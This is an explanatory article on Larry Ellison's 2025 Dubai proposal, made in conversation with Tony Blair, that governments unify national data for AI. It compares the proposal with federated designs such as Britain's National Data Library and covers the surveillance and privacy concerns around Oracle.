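# Tony Blair and Larry Ellison's 2025 World Governments Summit conversation on AI and state data

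## What Blair and Ellison said in Dubai

On 12 February 2025 Tony Blair, prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007, interviewed Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American software company Oracle, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. They discussed what governments should do about artificial intelligence, and Ellison said each country should gather all its public data, from farm maps to medical records and genomes, into one database that an AI model can use. The exchange drew attention well beyond the conference, partly because of the proposal and partly because Ellison's personal foundation is the largest known donor to Blair's policy institute.

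### The summit and the speakers

The World Governments Summit is an annual meeting in Dubai where heads of government, ministers and company executives discuss how states will work in future. The twelfth summit was held from 11 to 13 February 2025. More than 30 heads of state and government and 140 government delegations attended, according to the World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025), a press release about the Ellison session. The Circuit's *Dubai Future Foundation’s Belhoul goes full speed ahead*, reported from the summit, put attendance at about 6,000. AI was a theme throughout the programme, and Elon Musk and Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, also spoke.

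Oracle, which Ellison co-founded in 1977, became known for its database software, which large organisations use to store and search their records. It also sells electronic health-record systems and cloud services, which let customers rent computing power and storage in Oracle's data centres. Governments are important customers. Geoghegan and Bulman (2025) put Oracle's revenue from the British public sector since the start of 2022 at £1.1 billion in their New Statesman investigation, *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*. Ellison, who was 80 at the summit, is Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer.

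Blair runs the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI). The World Economic Forum's profile page, *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, describes it as a not-for-profit organisation that advises political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery, with technology as part of all three. Geoghegan and Bulman count more than 900 staff in at least 45 countries, and attribute much of TBI's growth to money the Larry Ellison Foundation has given since 2021. Neither Blair nor Ellison mentioned the funding on stage, according to Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, a longer version of their investigation.

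Blair sat alone on the stage in Dubai. Ellison, who was not in the city, spoke by video link from a giant screen above him. Arab News' *Governments need centralized AI centers with accurate data for better public services* (2025) gives the session's full title as "Reimagining Technology for Government: A conversation with Larry Ellison and Tony Blair". The Circuit had billed the two as interviewing each other, but Blair asked the questions and Ellison did most of the talking. The summit filmed the session, and the press accounts quote overlapping parts of it with small differences in wording.

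### Ellison's forecast for AI

Ellison opened with a joke about Musk, a close friend. Kumar (2025), in *WGS 2025* for Gulf News, reported that Blair asked him to compare the present technological revolution with the nineteenth-century Industrial Revolution. Ellison thought AI "a much bigger deal". The longest quotations in the business press are in *Oracle’s Larry Ellison on AI* (Evans, 2025), an admiring piece on the trade site Cloud Wars. In them Ellison recalls a speech some 18 months earlier in which he asked whether AI was the most important discovery in human history and answered "Maybe". By February 2025 he no longer had doubts, and ranked AI above electricity and everything else that had come before.

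Ellison said that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a system that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive "much sooner than anticipated", and that artificial superintelligence, which would exceed them, would follow in the "not-too-distant future". Geoghegan and Bulman describe this as a warning to the audience. The remarks Evans quotes read more like a promise that the next generation of models would reason faster than people and find things that human minds would miss. Ellison's main example was cancer. He said AI would detect tumours early and design a vaccine for each patient, matched to that person's genome and to the tumour's antigens (the molecules on it that an immune system can learn to attack).

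Ellison then turned from medicine to farming. He said Oracle had begun collecting satellite images "from Kenya to California" and was using them to predict harvests. Governments could use these forecasts to prepare for shortfalls, and individual farmers could use them to see which part of a field needed more water or fertiliser. Ellison also talked about efforts to breed rice and maize that need no fertiliser, which some countries cannot afford.

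Ellison presented the satellite forecasting of harvests as already under way, the new crops as still in development, and the personal cancer vaccines as yet to come. None of the press accounts includes a figure for how accurate the harvest forecasts were.

### "Unify all of their data"

Blair then asked what governments should do about this. Ellison replied that countries first need to "unify all of their data" so that an AI model can use it. He called this "the big step" and "the missing link".

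AI companies train their models mainly on text and images from the public internet, which doesn't include a country's health records or a register of what grows on each of its farms. A model can therefore answer many general questions about medicine or agriculture but not a minister's question about this year's maize. In Ellison's farming example, the model probably already has the country's climate data, but to predict output it also needs data on which crops are growing on which farms. So the government feeds in satellite images, then adds the roads, borders and utilities. Ellison said the aim was to tell the model "as much about my country as I can".

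The list for health was longer and more personal, covering all of a country's healthcare data, diagnostic data, electronic health records and genomic data (the DNA sequences of its people). Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025) adds procurement data, the records of what a government buys and from whom. Ellison also included social services.

Ellison said all this is currently scattered, so somebody who wants the facts about a country has to go to "these 3,000 databases" rather than one. *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), published in Fortune, reports the remark. The number seems to have been an illustration, since he gave no source for it and didn't tie it to a particular country. He proposed to "pipe" the data from the separate sources into a single database, according to extracts in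 The Sociable's *Oracle’s Larry Ellison calls for a ‘single, unified data platform’* (2025). A government could then "ask whatever question you like", he said, and the model would find the answer and recommend an action.

Ellison did not make clear whether the data would be centralised. He spoke of a "layer on top of all of this fragmented data", which could describe software that links databases without moving them. But the same sentence ends with a single database, and moving the data comes up elsewhere in the conversation, so he probably meant centralising it. He also did not specify whether companies would train models on national records or whether a finished model would only look things up in them. The Sociable assumed training, but Ellison spoke of giving a model "context" so that it can answer questions, which fits lookup better. The difference matters for privacy because a model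 can retain traces of the records it was trained on, while a government can cut off a model's access to a database.

Ellison named two countries as promising cases. He said the United Arab Emirates, the summit's host, was "incredibly rich in data" and had a "treasure" that could improve the quality and length of its people's lives. The other was Britain, where he said the National Health Service (NHS) has "an incredible amount of population data, but it's fragmented". Geoghegan and Bulman write that Blair nodded below the screen, holding a notebook with the TBI name on it.

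The advice was meant for every government in the hall, and Ellison spoke throughout of "a country" and "my country". Several headlines presented it as a plan for the United States, including Fortune's, although Quiroz-Gutierrez's first sentence refers to "the U.S. and other countries". Sherrer (2025), in *Ellison Thinks US Should Let Oracle AI Study All National Data*, went further and reported that Ellison had asked the United States to upload its data into an Oracle AI model. In the published quotations, Ellison refers only to "the AI model", without specifying whose. Oracle still has a clear commercial interest, since it sells databases and data centres.

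### Better services and less fraud

Ellison appealed partly to the electoral interests of the politicians in the audience, saying that people in a democracy expect good service from the state and that when they do not get it, "they vote us out of office". With all health data in one place, he said, AI could help manage the care of each patient and of the whole population, with earlier diagnosis, better treatment and lower costs. He made the same case for other social services, including housing support, and said governments could also "eliminate almost all of the fraud".

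Ellison cited the misspent money that Musk had supposedly uncovered as evidence that governments needed AI to fight fraud. Musk was then running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. The qualifier "supposed" appears in Quiroz-Gutierrez's report of the remark.

Ellison does not say in any of the accounts whether the records would include people's names. Some of the proposed uses, such as managing a patient's treatment or catching someone who claims a benefit twice, would make little sense without identifiable data, meaning records that can be tied to a particular person. Forecasting harvests would not require it.

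### Data centres and passwords

Ellison wanted a country's national database kept inside its borders. He argued that airports and ports need to be in the country "or they're not terribly useful", and that the same holds for data centres because of the privacy requirements around the data. According to the summit's press release, Ellison called for data centres to be "sovereign", which in context means located in the country whose data they hold. The comparison with airports does not settle who owns the building, who runs the machines or whose law binds the operator, since a foreign company can run an airport too.

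The data centres would also have to be secure. Ellison called present digital tools "primitive" and said that thieves steal passwords too easily. He described ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation out of its own data and demand payment to restore access, as "a very good business" that was growing every year. Oracle planned to drop passwords, and Ellison told Blair that 2025 would be the last year in which users typed one to get into an Oracle system. The computer would recognise the user's face and voice, with AI helping to confirm the match, and users might also have to put a finger on a key. Ellison presented this as protection against break-ins. It would identify people logging in to a system, which is a narrower use than identifying people in the street.

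Neither the press reports of the session nor the organisers' own release mentions cameras, policing or the monitoring of citizens. The closest topics they report are fraud detection and biometric logins. The line about citizens being on their "best behavior", which later circulated alongside the Dubai remarks, comes from a meeting Oracle held with financial analysts in September 2024. Even Naked Capitalism's *Larry Ellison’s Dark Vision for OUR Future* (2025), a hostile commentary, places it there. The article sets out to show that Ellison favours mass surveillance and links to a video of the whole Dubai exchange, yet it takes its surveillance quotations from the previous year, which is fairly good evidence that nothing similar came up in Dubai.

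### Blair's part in the exchange

Press accounts include little of what Blair said. They report two questions from him, one on the Industrial Revolution and one on what governments should do, and both openly invited Ellison to set out his views. None of the accounts reports Blair pressing Ellison on privacy, the risk that a single breach could expose so much data, or what Oracle stood to earn. The Circuit described the session as covering both the promise and the threats of AI, but the only threat in its report is poor data security, which Ellison raised as a reason to modernise.

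Longer quotations from Blair circulated online, mostly among critics of both men, but do not appear in the news reports. In them, Blair also asks about digital infrastructure and digital identity. He comes closest to challenging Ellison with a question that led Ellison to concede that governments are reluctant to store their data in other countries. Blair says the hardest part is getting people in government to understand how much is going to change, and ends by calling AI an opportunity to reimagine how the state functions and what it can provide for citizens.

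That closing thought was familiar TBI language. In January 2024 the institute's opinion article in The National, *How should we reimagine government for the 21st century* (2024), had set out what TBI calls the "Reimagined State", driven mainly by AI. A month later Blair took part in *Reimagining the State* (2024), a roundtable at that year's World Governments Summit in Dubai on how AI could transform government and public services. The other speakers included the prime minister of Albania, ministers from Rwanda, Barbados and the Philippines, and Mike Sicilia, an executive vice president of Oracle.

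## The case for one national database, and the alternative of linked ones

Ellison's case for a unified national database comes down to four steps:

1. AI models learn mainly from public material on the internet.
2. They therefore lack a country's own records.
3. Those records lie scattered across many separate databases.
4. So a government has to bring them together in one database before a model can answer questions about the country.

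The first three steps are broadly right. British officials make a similar point to the third in *Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (2026), a post on the official Data in Government blog, where they write that public services often keep their own versions of the same data. The fourth step is weak because a model can also query databases that stay where they are. This alternative, called federated data sharing, leaves each dataset with the body that holds it and sets common rules for how others may link or query it. The British government has chosen this approach, and so did TBI in a report published thirteen days after the Dubai session.

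### What joined records can do

Ellison's claims are most convincing for problems that require combining records from different bodies. Suppose a family doctor has noted that a patient is tired and losing weight, a hospital laboratory has a slightly odd blood result, and a genetics service knows of an inherited risk. None of these would cause much alarm alone, but a model that had all three might suggest a cancer test months earlier. People often commit fraud by telling two agencies different things, such as claiming unemployment benefit from one while declaring wages to another. In crop planning, a ministry with both satellite images and a farm register can order grain before a shortage pushes up the price.

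A single database would also save time. In *Governing in the Age of AI*, the TBI report on Britain's planned National Data Library (NDL), Johnson and Refsum (2025) write that users can spend months getting access to datasets very similar to ones their own institution already uses. The NDL is the government's programme to make public-sector data easier to find, link and use. Johnson and Refsum also describe New Zealand's Integrated Data Infrastructure, a centralised platform that links records from across government, and credit it with major insights in health, education and social policy. This platform is probably the best evidence for centralising, but it is much narrower than Ellison's proposal. Its records are stripped of names and other direct identifiers, and mainly officials and academics use it.

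The United Arab Emirates, which Ellison praised in Dubai for its wealth of data, is moving closer to his model. Aldane reports in *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority* that the government is creating a single authority to take charge of public data, AI work and other digital services, though this authority would not have to keep the data in one database.

### Does a model need one database?

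To answer a question about a country, a model has to access the right records, match those about the same person or place, and interpret them correctly. It can do this with several databases, for example by querying the farm register and the satellite archive separately and combining the results.

Training a model on the records is harder. To learn which treatments help people return to work, an algorithm needs many people's medical and employment histories together, which is difficult when they are held in different systems. Johnson and Refsum concede that federated systems often cause problems for machine learning. They suggest creating some "pre-linked" datasets, which are joined copies kept ready for a particular use. So Ellison has a point about training, but it supports a limited number of joined datasets, each with a purpose, rather than a single database of everything.

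Moving data into one place also does not improve its quality. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that works on how organisations share data, built a prototype called NDL-Lite that brought together more than 100,000 public datasets. Horton (2026) reported the results in March 2026 in *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI*. Several datasets labelled "crime" were different local authority releases that could not be combined because they followed no shared standard. One Home Office dataset had not changed since 2018. When AI systems could not reach or interpret the official figures, they used news articles and commercial databases instead.

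All of this data was public and the ODI had put it on one platform, yet the models still struggled. The test did not cover medical or tax files, which may be in better or worse order. Still, it suggests that Ellison's "missing link" is partly the work of labelling, updating and standardising records, which a government has to do whether it builds one database or links several.

### One question under both designs

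Johnson and Refsum propose linking records from the National Health Service (NHS) with those of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry that pays benefits, to design programmes that help people return to work. Suppose a planner at the DWP wants to know whether faster physiotherapy gets people with back pain into jobs sooner, and which towns need more of it. NHS records show who had treatment and when, while DWP records show who was claiming benefits and when they stopped.

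With a unified national database, both bodies copy their full records to a central platform in advance and keep the copies up to date. The platform matches patients to claimants, and the planner gets an answer within minutes. Access rules can hide names and unrelated illnesses from the planner. But the platform holds everyone's records, including those of people who have never had a bad back or claimed a benefit. The operator's administrators may be able to access all of them, and the NHS no longer decides whether to allow each use.

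With federated sharing, the records stay with the NHS and the DWP, and the planner applies to use them for this one question. If the application succeeds, each body extracts data on only the people and details the question requires. In a common arrangement, a separate linking service receives names and dates of birth but no diagnoses, works out which records belong to the same person, and gives each person a code. The planner then sees the coded records inside a secure computer system and may take out totals for each town, but not the records themselves. This is slower than using a single database and still creates a joined copy, but the copy is small and the planner can delete it when the work is done.

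A job adviser helping a particular claimant needs identifiable data rather than coded records, but not necessarily a shared database. The adviser's software could request a single fact about a named person from the NHS, such as when a course of treatment ends. The NHS system could then check that the law allows disclosure, send the answer and log the request. Estonia's X-Road, a network for secure exchange between separate government systems, works broadly like this, though Johnson and Refsum note that it still requires lengthy paperwork between the body that holds the data and the one requesting it.

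### Breaches, new uses and foreign suppliers

The most obvious objection to a single database is that one breach could expose everything. Quiroz-Gutierrez raised it in his report on the session, noting that American officials had blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government for a "major incident" at the US Treasury two months earlier. Ellison's answer was that existing systems are primitive and governments need to modernise them.

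He may be right that one well-defended system is harder to break into than thousands of neglected ones. If, to use invented numbers, 3,000 databases of equal size each have a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the country loses 2% of its records a year on average. A single database with a 1% chance loses only 1% on average, but a breach exposes every record at once. The 3,000 separate systems would almost never all fail together unless they shared the same flaw. The joined records are also more valuable to a thief, who gets a person's illnesses, income and address in one file. Because people can't change their genomes after a leak, a government has good reason to worry more about the worst case than the average.

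Another objection is that data collected for one purpose can be used for another. People tell doctors things to get treatment, but Ellison's list of benefits also includes using national data to catch fraud. Once the records are combined, each further use needs only a new permission, and some critics of the Dubai proposal feared that it would end in general surveillance. The usual reply is to propose laws, access controls and logs. These help, but a later government that already holds the data can change the rules.

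Distrust also damages the data. Johnson and Refsum write that past changes to health-data law led to waves of opt-outs, which left the remaining records less representative of the population. They cite care.data, an abandoned scheme to pool records from family doctors, as a warning about ignoring public concerns. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026) reports that participants in focus groups run for the British government in February and March 2025 wanted to know who could access which data and why. The Bennett Institute's *What the National Data Library should look like* (2025), written by health-data researchers at Oxford, argues that large "black boxes" of all citizens' data, run by one organisation behind closed doors, have already failed.

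Keeping the data centre inside the country, as Ellison wanted, does not guarantee that the country controls the data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. If prices rise or relations worsen, a government may also find it slow and expensive to move a whole country's records to another supplier. TBI has tended to stress the danger of moving too slowly. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, warn that leaders who do not deploy AI quickly will lose influence at home and abroad, which is a reason to use AI but not to give one company all the records.

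Federated systems have this problem too, because the separate bodies may all rent space from the same foreign company, though each can at least switch suppliers separately. Johnson and Refsum suggest that the NDL share computing capacity that the public sector owns or allocates, partly to avoid dependence on one vendor.

### How close TBI's plan comes to Ellison's

TBI published the NDL report on 25 February 2025 with The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank. Its diagnosis is close to Ellison's. The outside supporters who signed the foreword call the country's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose", and Johnson and Refsum want AI to use the data the government holds. But they all disagree with him about the remedy. The signatories promise that the NDL "will not centralise data", and Johnson and Refsum rule out "a giant data lake". They warn that a rigid central model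 would risk repeating the failures of earlier government IT projects.

The report proposes three phases. In the first six months, the NDL would work mostly with anonymised and de-identified data and speed up approvals. It would not yet provide access to health records, so the report's return-to-work example would not be possible until later. Between six months and three years, the government would build the federated system and some pre-linked datasets. From the third to the fifth year, the NDL would become a "unified, scalable platform" that could link identifiable data.

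Linking records about named people requires a reliable way to tell them apart. An NHS number identifies a patient and a national insurance number identifies a worker or claimant, but neither number shows that both belong to the same person. Departments can compare names and addresses, but this leads to errors when people move house or share a name. Johnson and Refsum therefore want every person to have one identifier across public services.

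This narrows the gap with Ellison considerably. By the final phase, an authorised official could get answers about a named person from several departments, which is much of what Ellison wanted a unified database for. The main remaining difference is in who holds the data and who can use it. Departments would keep their own records, only accredited officials and approved researchers could use identifiable data, and a thief who broke into one department would not get the rest. But pre-linked datasets are small central copies, and the more of them a government keeps, the smaller this difference becomes. Under the report's proposals, a single committee would also take over the departments' authority to approve requests, with a target of two weeks for each. A federated system protects people partly because the body that collected their data can refuse to share it, and this change would weaken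 that protection.

The report's financial case is thin. Johnson and Refsum estimate that an initial investment of up to £200 million could bring benefits of more than £1 billion. The investment covers ten projects at about £20 million each, a figure they base on two earlier government schemes, for border data and Covid-19 data. The news stories they cite for both are about contracts with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. They get the £1 billion by multiplying the cost by five, the return reported in an interim evaluation of ADR UK, a programme that gives researchers access to administrative records. A research programme's return may be a poor guide to projects that change how hospitals or job centres work. They also give a figure of £13 billion a year for the full system. It is an even weaker forecast for the NDL, because it comes from an estimate that better access to data in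 general could be worth £319 billion by 2050.

The Open Data Institute (ODI) welcomed the report in its response, *National Data Library*, and agreed that the data should not be centralised. Its main objection was to the universal identifier, which it said could create "centralised vulnerabilities" and imbalances of power even when the records are kept separate. It also worried that fees for commercial users would create new inequalities in access. It thought the timetable was too fast and preferred twelve months for the first phase, and it wanted the public to have more say in how the library is run. The ODI was a sympathetic critic, since Johnson and Refsum had cited its work and suggested it for a place on the NDL's board.

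The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) has kept to linked data since then. In *AI Won’t Transform Government Without Governable Data* (2026), a commentary TBI published in May, Estonia's former chief data officer argues for "governed data sharing" between institutions, with a legal basis, a clear purpose and a record of each use. The author found that the data often sat in another institution, lawyers disagreed about whether anyone could use it, or nobody had the authority to fix the whole service, and that these problems were harder than the technology. Even in Estonia, where a Data Tracker shows citizens which institutions have used their data, public bodies had only got as far as plans for implementing it everywhere by the end of 2025. Blair himself has given broader warnings, saying in September 2026 that AI must be at the heart of intelligence operations and that politicians who failed to adapt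 risked "profound and compounding disadvantage", as Harding (2026) reported in *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*.

### The National Data Library in late 2026

The British government has so far built something much smaller than either Ellison or TBI had in mind. It has set aside more than £100 million for the NDL, according to *National Data Library* (2026), a January progress update from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In November 2025 it awarded a £650,000 contract for a blueprint of a federated system, according to the OECD's *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026).

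The library opened to the public in June 2026 as a new version of data.gov.uk, the government's open data website since 2010. It held only non-personal, aggregated data at launch, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026). Ian Murray, then the digital minister, told the journalist James O'Malley that departments would still hold their own data, but that in a "utopian world" the library would also bring together personal data for the individual's benefit. O'Malley complains in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is* that the library's team has no power to make other departments open up their data or follow standards. Murray preferred "more carrot than stick" in getting departments to cooperate.

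Alongside the website, the government is running several trial projects on joining up data. The one announced with the launch involves councils in Leeds, Liverpool and west London, and explores whether sharing health, education and childcare records could help children start school with the basic skills they need. Another, which DSIT announced in January, is similar to the return-to-work example and explores whether sharing information between services could spare people with long-term health conditions from repeating themselves and help more of them find or keep a job. Researchers will get access to health data through a separate Health Data Research Service, which is due to start by December 2026 and be fully running in December 2030.

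Officials have also become more definite about the design. In September 2026 Data in Government reported, after a year's study, that better use of data "does not require the creation of a single, centralised database". It proposed "reference spines", shared ways to confirm that records in different systems concern the same person, organisation or place. Britain already has one for property, which gives each address a standard reference number, but public bodies don't use it consistently. The spine for people would serve some of the same purposes as TBI's universal identifier and raise some of the same worries. The government planned to publish a fuller data strategy in the autumn.

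The website's team has more modest goals. By August 2026 it had published over 70 collections of popular datasets and removed more than 60,000 broken links, according to the October roadmap of the National Data Library (2026). The team next plans to improve search and make the platform more reliable. Tools for exchanging data between public bodies, and the power to impose standards on them, are out of scope for now. The planner with a question about back pain could look up published statistics on the site, but could not use it to link NHS records to benefit claims.

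## The surveillance remarks and the public reaction

On 12 September 2024, five months before the Dubai summit, Ellison told a meeting of financial analysts that "citizens will be on their best behavior" because cameras would be recording everything. Critics of the Dubai proposal have since quoted the remark, often without its date, and at least one blogger has presented it as something Ellison said to Blair.

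### What Ellison told the analysts

Oracle (2024) lists a replay of Ellison's question-and-answer session at the meeting, which ran for about 75 minutes. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* quotes at length from the part about surveillance, most of which concerns the police. Ellison described a body camera with two lenses on an officer's vest, connected to the officer's smartphone. He said it was always on and cost $70, compared with perhaps $7,000 for an ordinary one. An officer could ask for privacy to use the bathroom or have lunch with friends, but the camera would keep recording, and nobody could watch that part without a court order.

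The video would go to police headquarters, where AI would monitor it. Ellison cited a case in Memphis in which five officers beat a man to death. He said the AI in his system would recognise such an attack as it happened, set off an alarm and notify the police chief. He said the police would therefore be on their best behaviour, and so would citizens, "because we're constantly recording and reporting everything that's going on".

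Ellison's plans went beyond body cameras. AI cameras in schools would spot anyone who did not belong there, and drones would follow fleeing cars so that the police did not have to chase them. Business Insider, which first reported the remarks, also mentions security cameras, doorbell cameras and dashboard cameras. This surveillance would cover the public as well as the police, since a body camera films whoever the officer is facing and a doorbell camera films people who have no dealings with the police.

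The best-known version of the quotation makes Ellison's remarks sound more sinister than 404 Media's longer text does. In Business Insider's report, he says that AI will report problems "to the appropriate person", and the sentence about citizens follows immediately. In 404 Media's text, the sentence about citizens comes earlier, right after a matching one about the police, and the problems that AI reports are police misconduct. Unless Ellison repeated himself, Business Insider joined two parts of his answer in the wrong order. Several later articles use Business Insider's version.

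Constant recording may also improve behaviour less than Ellison expected. 404 Media notes that researchers have found no consistent effect of body cameras on police conduct, partly because officers filmed using violence often face no serious consequences. Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, gives the example of a Miami-Dade officer who used excessive force on an American football player while his colleagues' cameras were running. Ellison could answer that his system, unlike an ordinary body camera, would alert a supervisor in time to intervene. But the AI would have to distinguish an assault from a lawful arrest, and 404 Media lists many errors by similar products, including school weapon detectors that mistook notebooks for weapons.

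### How the quotation became attached to Dubai

In Fortune on 17 September 2024, Hetzner compared Ellison's vision with Orwell's *1984* and China's social credit system. Sherrer connected the remarks to Dubai in eWeek on 14 February 2025, writing that critics saw a consolidated database as a possible first step towards mass surveillance, which Ellison had supported the previous September. Quiroz-Gutierrez covered Dubai for Fortune the same day but did not use the quotation, although the magazine had reported it earlier. Later that month, a long Naked Capitalism article included both Ellison's September and Dubai statements. Sherrer and Naked Capitalism both dated the September remarks correctly.

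The quotation returned to the news in September 2025 after President Trump signed an order clearing the way for American investors to take over TikTok's US business. Oracle was likely to be one of the buyers and to oversee the app's algorithm and security. Ma (2025), in *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’*, wrote on 28 September that this gave the year-old comments "fresh relevance". Naked Capitalism's *Tony Blair and Larry Ellison Make One Hell of a Partnership* (2025) also started from the TikTok deal, but argued that what Ellison was doing with Blair deserved more attention.

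On 26 September the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a national digital identity scheme that people would have to use to prove their right to work. TBI had published a paper calling for digital IDs 48 hours earlier, as Democracy for Sale's *Tony Blair* pointed out, and in October Tony Blair Institute's *Digital ID* (2025) called the announcement "a landmark moment". The scheme gave its opponents a reason to quote Ellison, Blair's largest known donor, on watching citizens, and they became less careful about when he had made the remarks.

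Democracy for Sale quoted the line without a date or place. Public's *Total Surveillance, Censorship, And Behavior Control Are Real Goals Of Digital ID*, an article by the American journalist Michael Shellenberger, quoted what Ellison told Blair "in February of this year" and then introduced the remark about citizens' behaviour with "In September". A reader would naturally conclude that Ellison made that remark after Dubai, to explain why he wanted the data in one place. The article also printed a shortened version in which citizens behave because "we're constantly watching", but in 404 Media's text those words are in the sentence about the police.

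In December the British news site The Nerve (2025) used the quotation, again without a date, to argue against digital ID, presenting it as proof of Ellison's views on mass data collection. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr wrote the article the day after Parliament debated a petition with nearly three million signatures against the scheme. An anonymous blog post, swop's *Using AI to fight AI*, went furthest by putting the sentence at the start of Ellison's reply to Blair, directly before his call for countries to unify their data.

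None of the press accounts of the Dubai conversation includes the line. Even The Sociable, which quotes Ellison at length in an article warning of rule by algorithm, omits it. The accounts are not a full transcript, but Ellison's critics are unlikely to have missed such a remark.

### Could the database be used for surveillance?

Even when correctly dated, the quotation raises a reasonable question about surveillance under the Dubai proposal. The system Ellison described to the analysts would watch people in public in real time, whereas a unified national database would hold what public bodies have already recorded about them. But a government could learn a great deal about its citizens from those records alone.

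One use of AI that Ellison proposed in Dubai was fraud detection. If a woman claims housing support as the only adult in her home, but a man has given his doctor the same address, a model with access to both records could flag her claim without using cameras. The man might be a partner she has hidden from the authorities, or a brother who has his post sent there. To find false claims, the model has to check all the honest ones too, so everyone who receives support comes under some suspicion. Ruth Ehrlich of the civil-liberties group Liberty told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that risk assessments had wrongly flagged 200,000 people in Britain for housing benefit fraud, and that some then had difficulty paying their rent.

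Genomic data carries a different risk because people share much of their DNA with relatives. A government that holds one person's genome can use it to help identify a brother or cousin who never gave a sample. This may be hard with a research database that has no names, but not with one that doctors also use to treat patients.

To reproduce what Ellison described to the analysts, a government would need live video from streets and vehicles, software to recognise the people in it, officials to receive the alerts, and the legal power to use health and welfare records for policing. He is not reported to have asked for any of these in Dubai. The face recognition he discussed with Blair was for logging in to computers.

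A collection of named photographs could link the two systems, and doing so would be more a political decision than a technical problem. Silkie Carlo, the director of the privacy group Big Brother Watch, told the same committee that the British government was already using its passport database for facial recognition searches. If a camera's software can match a face to a passport, the police have a name, and they could use a unified database to find the rest of that person's file.

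The September remarks are therefore good evidence of how Ellison feels about constant recording, which he presented as a benefit, but poor evidence of what he wanted the governments in Dubai to build. However, he told the analysts that a court order would protect an officer's private moments, and no account of Dubai reports him proposing a similar rule for who could search a citizen's records.

### Reaction from the press and commentators

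Business and technology reporters mostly treated the Dubai session as news about Oracle and the AI industry. They worried mainly about security, as in Quiroz-Gutierrez's point about hackers. The headline of TechRadar's *Oracle head Larry Ellison wants to put all America's data* warns readers that the data would include their DNA, but most of the article describes the benefits Ellison promised. It also reports that Oracle was prepared to build a large central system for governments. Sherrer was unusual in raising surveillance, and she did not name the critics she cited.

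Commentators were much more hostile. The Sociable asked what would be left for voters to decide if AI told governments what to do, and whether they would be choosing a party or the algorithm behind it. Naked Capitalism was more concerned with Ellison's influence over the Trump administration and the Starmer government. Shellenberger thought the real purpose of digital ID was to control the population, a claim that goes well beyond his evidence. He had better grounds for saying that separate logins limit what a thief can reach.

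The most measured criticism came from Cori Crider, an honorary professor of law at University College London. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin quote her in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* as saying that the NHS should of course use data better to help patients, "but what's good for Larry Ellison may not be best for the NHS". Her objection is about who gains from the records, so it would still apply if nobody used them for surveillance.

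### What civil-liberties groups said

Few civil-liberties groups seem to have responded to the Dubai session itself. There appears to be no statement on it from Big Brother Watch, the digital-rights campaigners at Open Rights Group, or medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records. All three have criticised government databases, but in response to other plans.

Carlo, Ehrlich and James Baker of Open Rights Group gave evidence on the British digital ID scheme to the Home Affairs Committee on 18 November 2025 (*Harnessing the potential of new digital forms of identification*, 2025). None of them mentioned Ellison, Oracle or Dubai, but several of their objections would also apply to his proposal. Carlo said that government databases should not be merged, and gave the example of a tax official who could see a person's medical records. Ehrlich warned that linking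 health, education and welfare data would let the authorities build "a very detailed, intimate picture of a person".

Baker asked the MPs to imagine what the politician they disagreed with most could do with such a system. He also described research in Wales that found migrants were avoiding the doctor because they feared their data would reach immigration officers. This avoidance is a practical problem for Ellison's health plans as well as a matter of rights, because a model can't diagnose people early if they have stopped going to the doctor.

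All three could accept a voluntary digital identity scheme in principle, and Ehrlich wanted "firewalls" to stop departments sharing data they do not need. TBI's witness at the same hearing, Alexander Iosad, argued for digital ID but said he did not think anyone there was talking about "one massive central database". Nine months earlier, Ellison had asked governments for something very close to such a database, although for AI rather than for identity checks.

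Thirteen organisations later signed a briefing against mandatory digital ID, which Big Brother Watch coordinated for the debate on 8 December. Statewatch published the briefing in *UK* (2025). The government made the scheme optional in January 2026, according to pq-cybarg's *Tony Blair Institute → UK Digital ID → Oracle*, a personal website.

### The lawsuit over Oracle's data profiles

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had a more direct dispute with Oracle that began well before the Dubai summit. ICCL senior fellow Johnny Ryan and two other plaintiffs sued the company in a federal court in California on 19 August 2022, as Law Society of Ireland's *Oracle faces class action over privacy* (2022) reported. They accused Oracle of collecting personal information without consent and selling it to third parties. Stempel's Reuters report, *Oracle reaches $115 million consumer privacy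 settlement*, put the number of people with "digital dossiers" at hundreds of millions, while heise online's *Settlement* gave the plaintiffs' figure as around five billion.

According to an ICCL statement that Naked Capitalism quotes, the profiles covered people's purchases, movements, income and political views. One database had a record of a German man who used a prepaid card to place a €10 bet on a video-game tournament.

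Oracle agreed to pay $115 million and denied wrongdoing. The parties filed the settlement on 18 July 2024, a month after Oracle announced that it would close its advertising technology business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Will Pay $115 Million to Settle Customer-Tracking Lawsuit* (2024). The deal still needed a judge's approval. Naked Capitalism later reported that more than 3.2 million people had claimed a share and would each get about $25.

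In the complaint, posted online by their law firm Lieff Cabraser (2022), the plaintiffs asked the court to rule that Oracle's conduct was unlawful. A settlement does not give them that ruling. The case was also about commercial data for advertisers, not government records, so it does not show how Oracle would treat a national database. It is still relevant to whether people should trust the company with one, because the plaintiffs alleged that Oracle had combined scattered facts about people without their consent. Ellison made his remarks to the analysts eight weeks after the filing.

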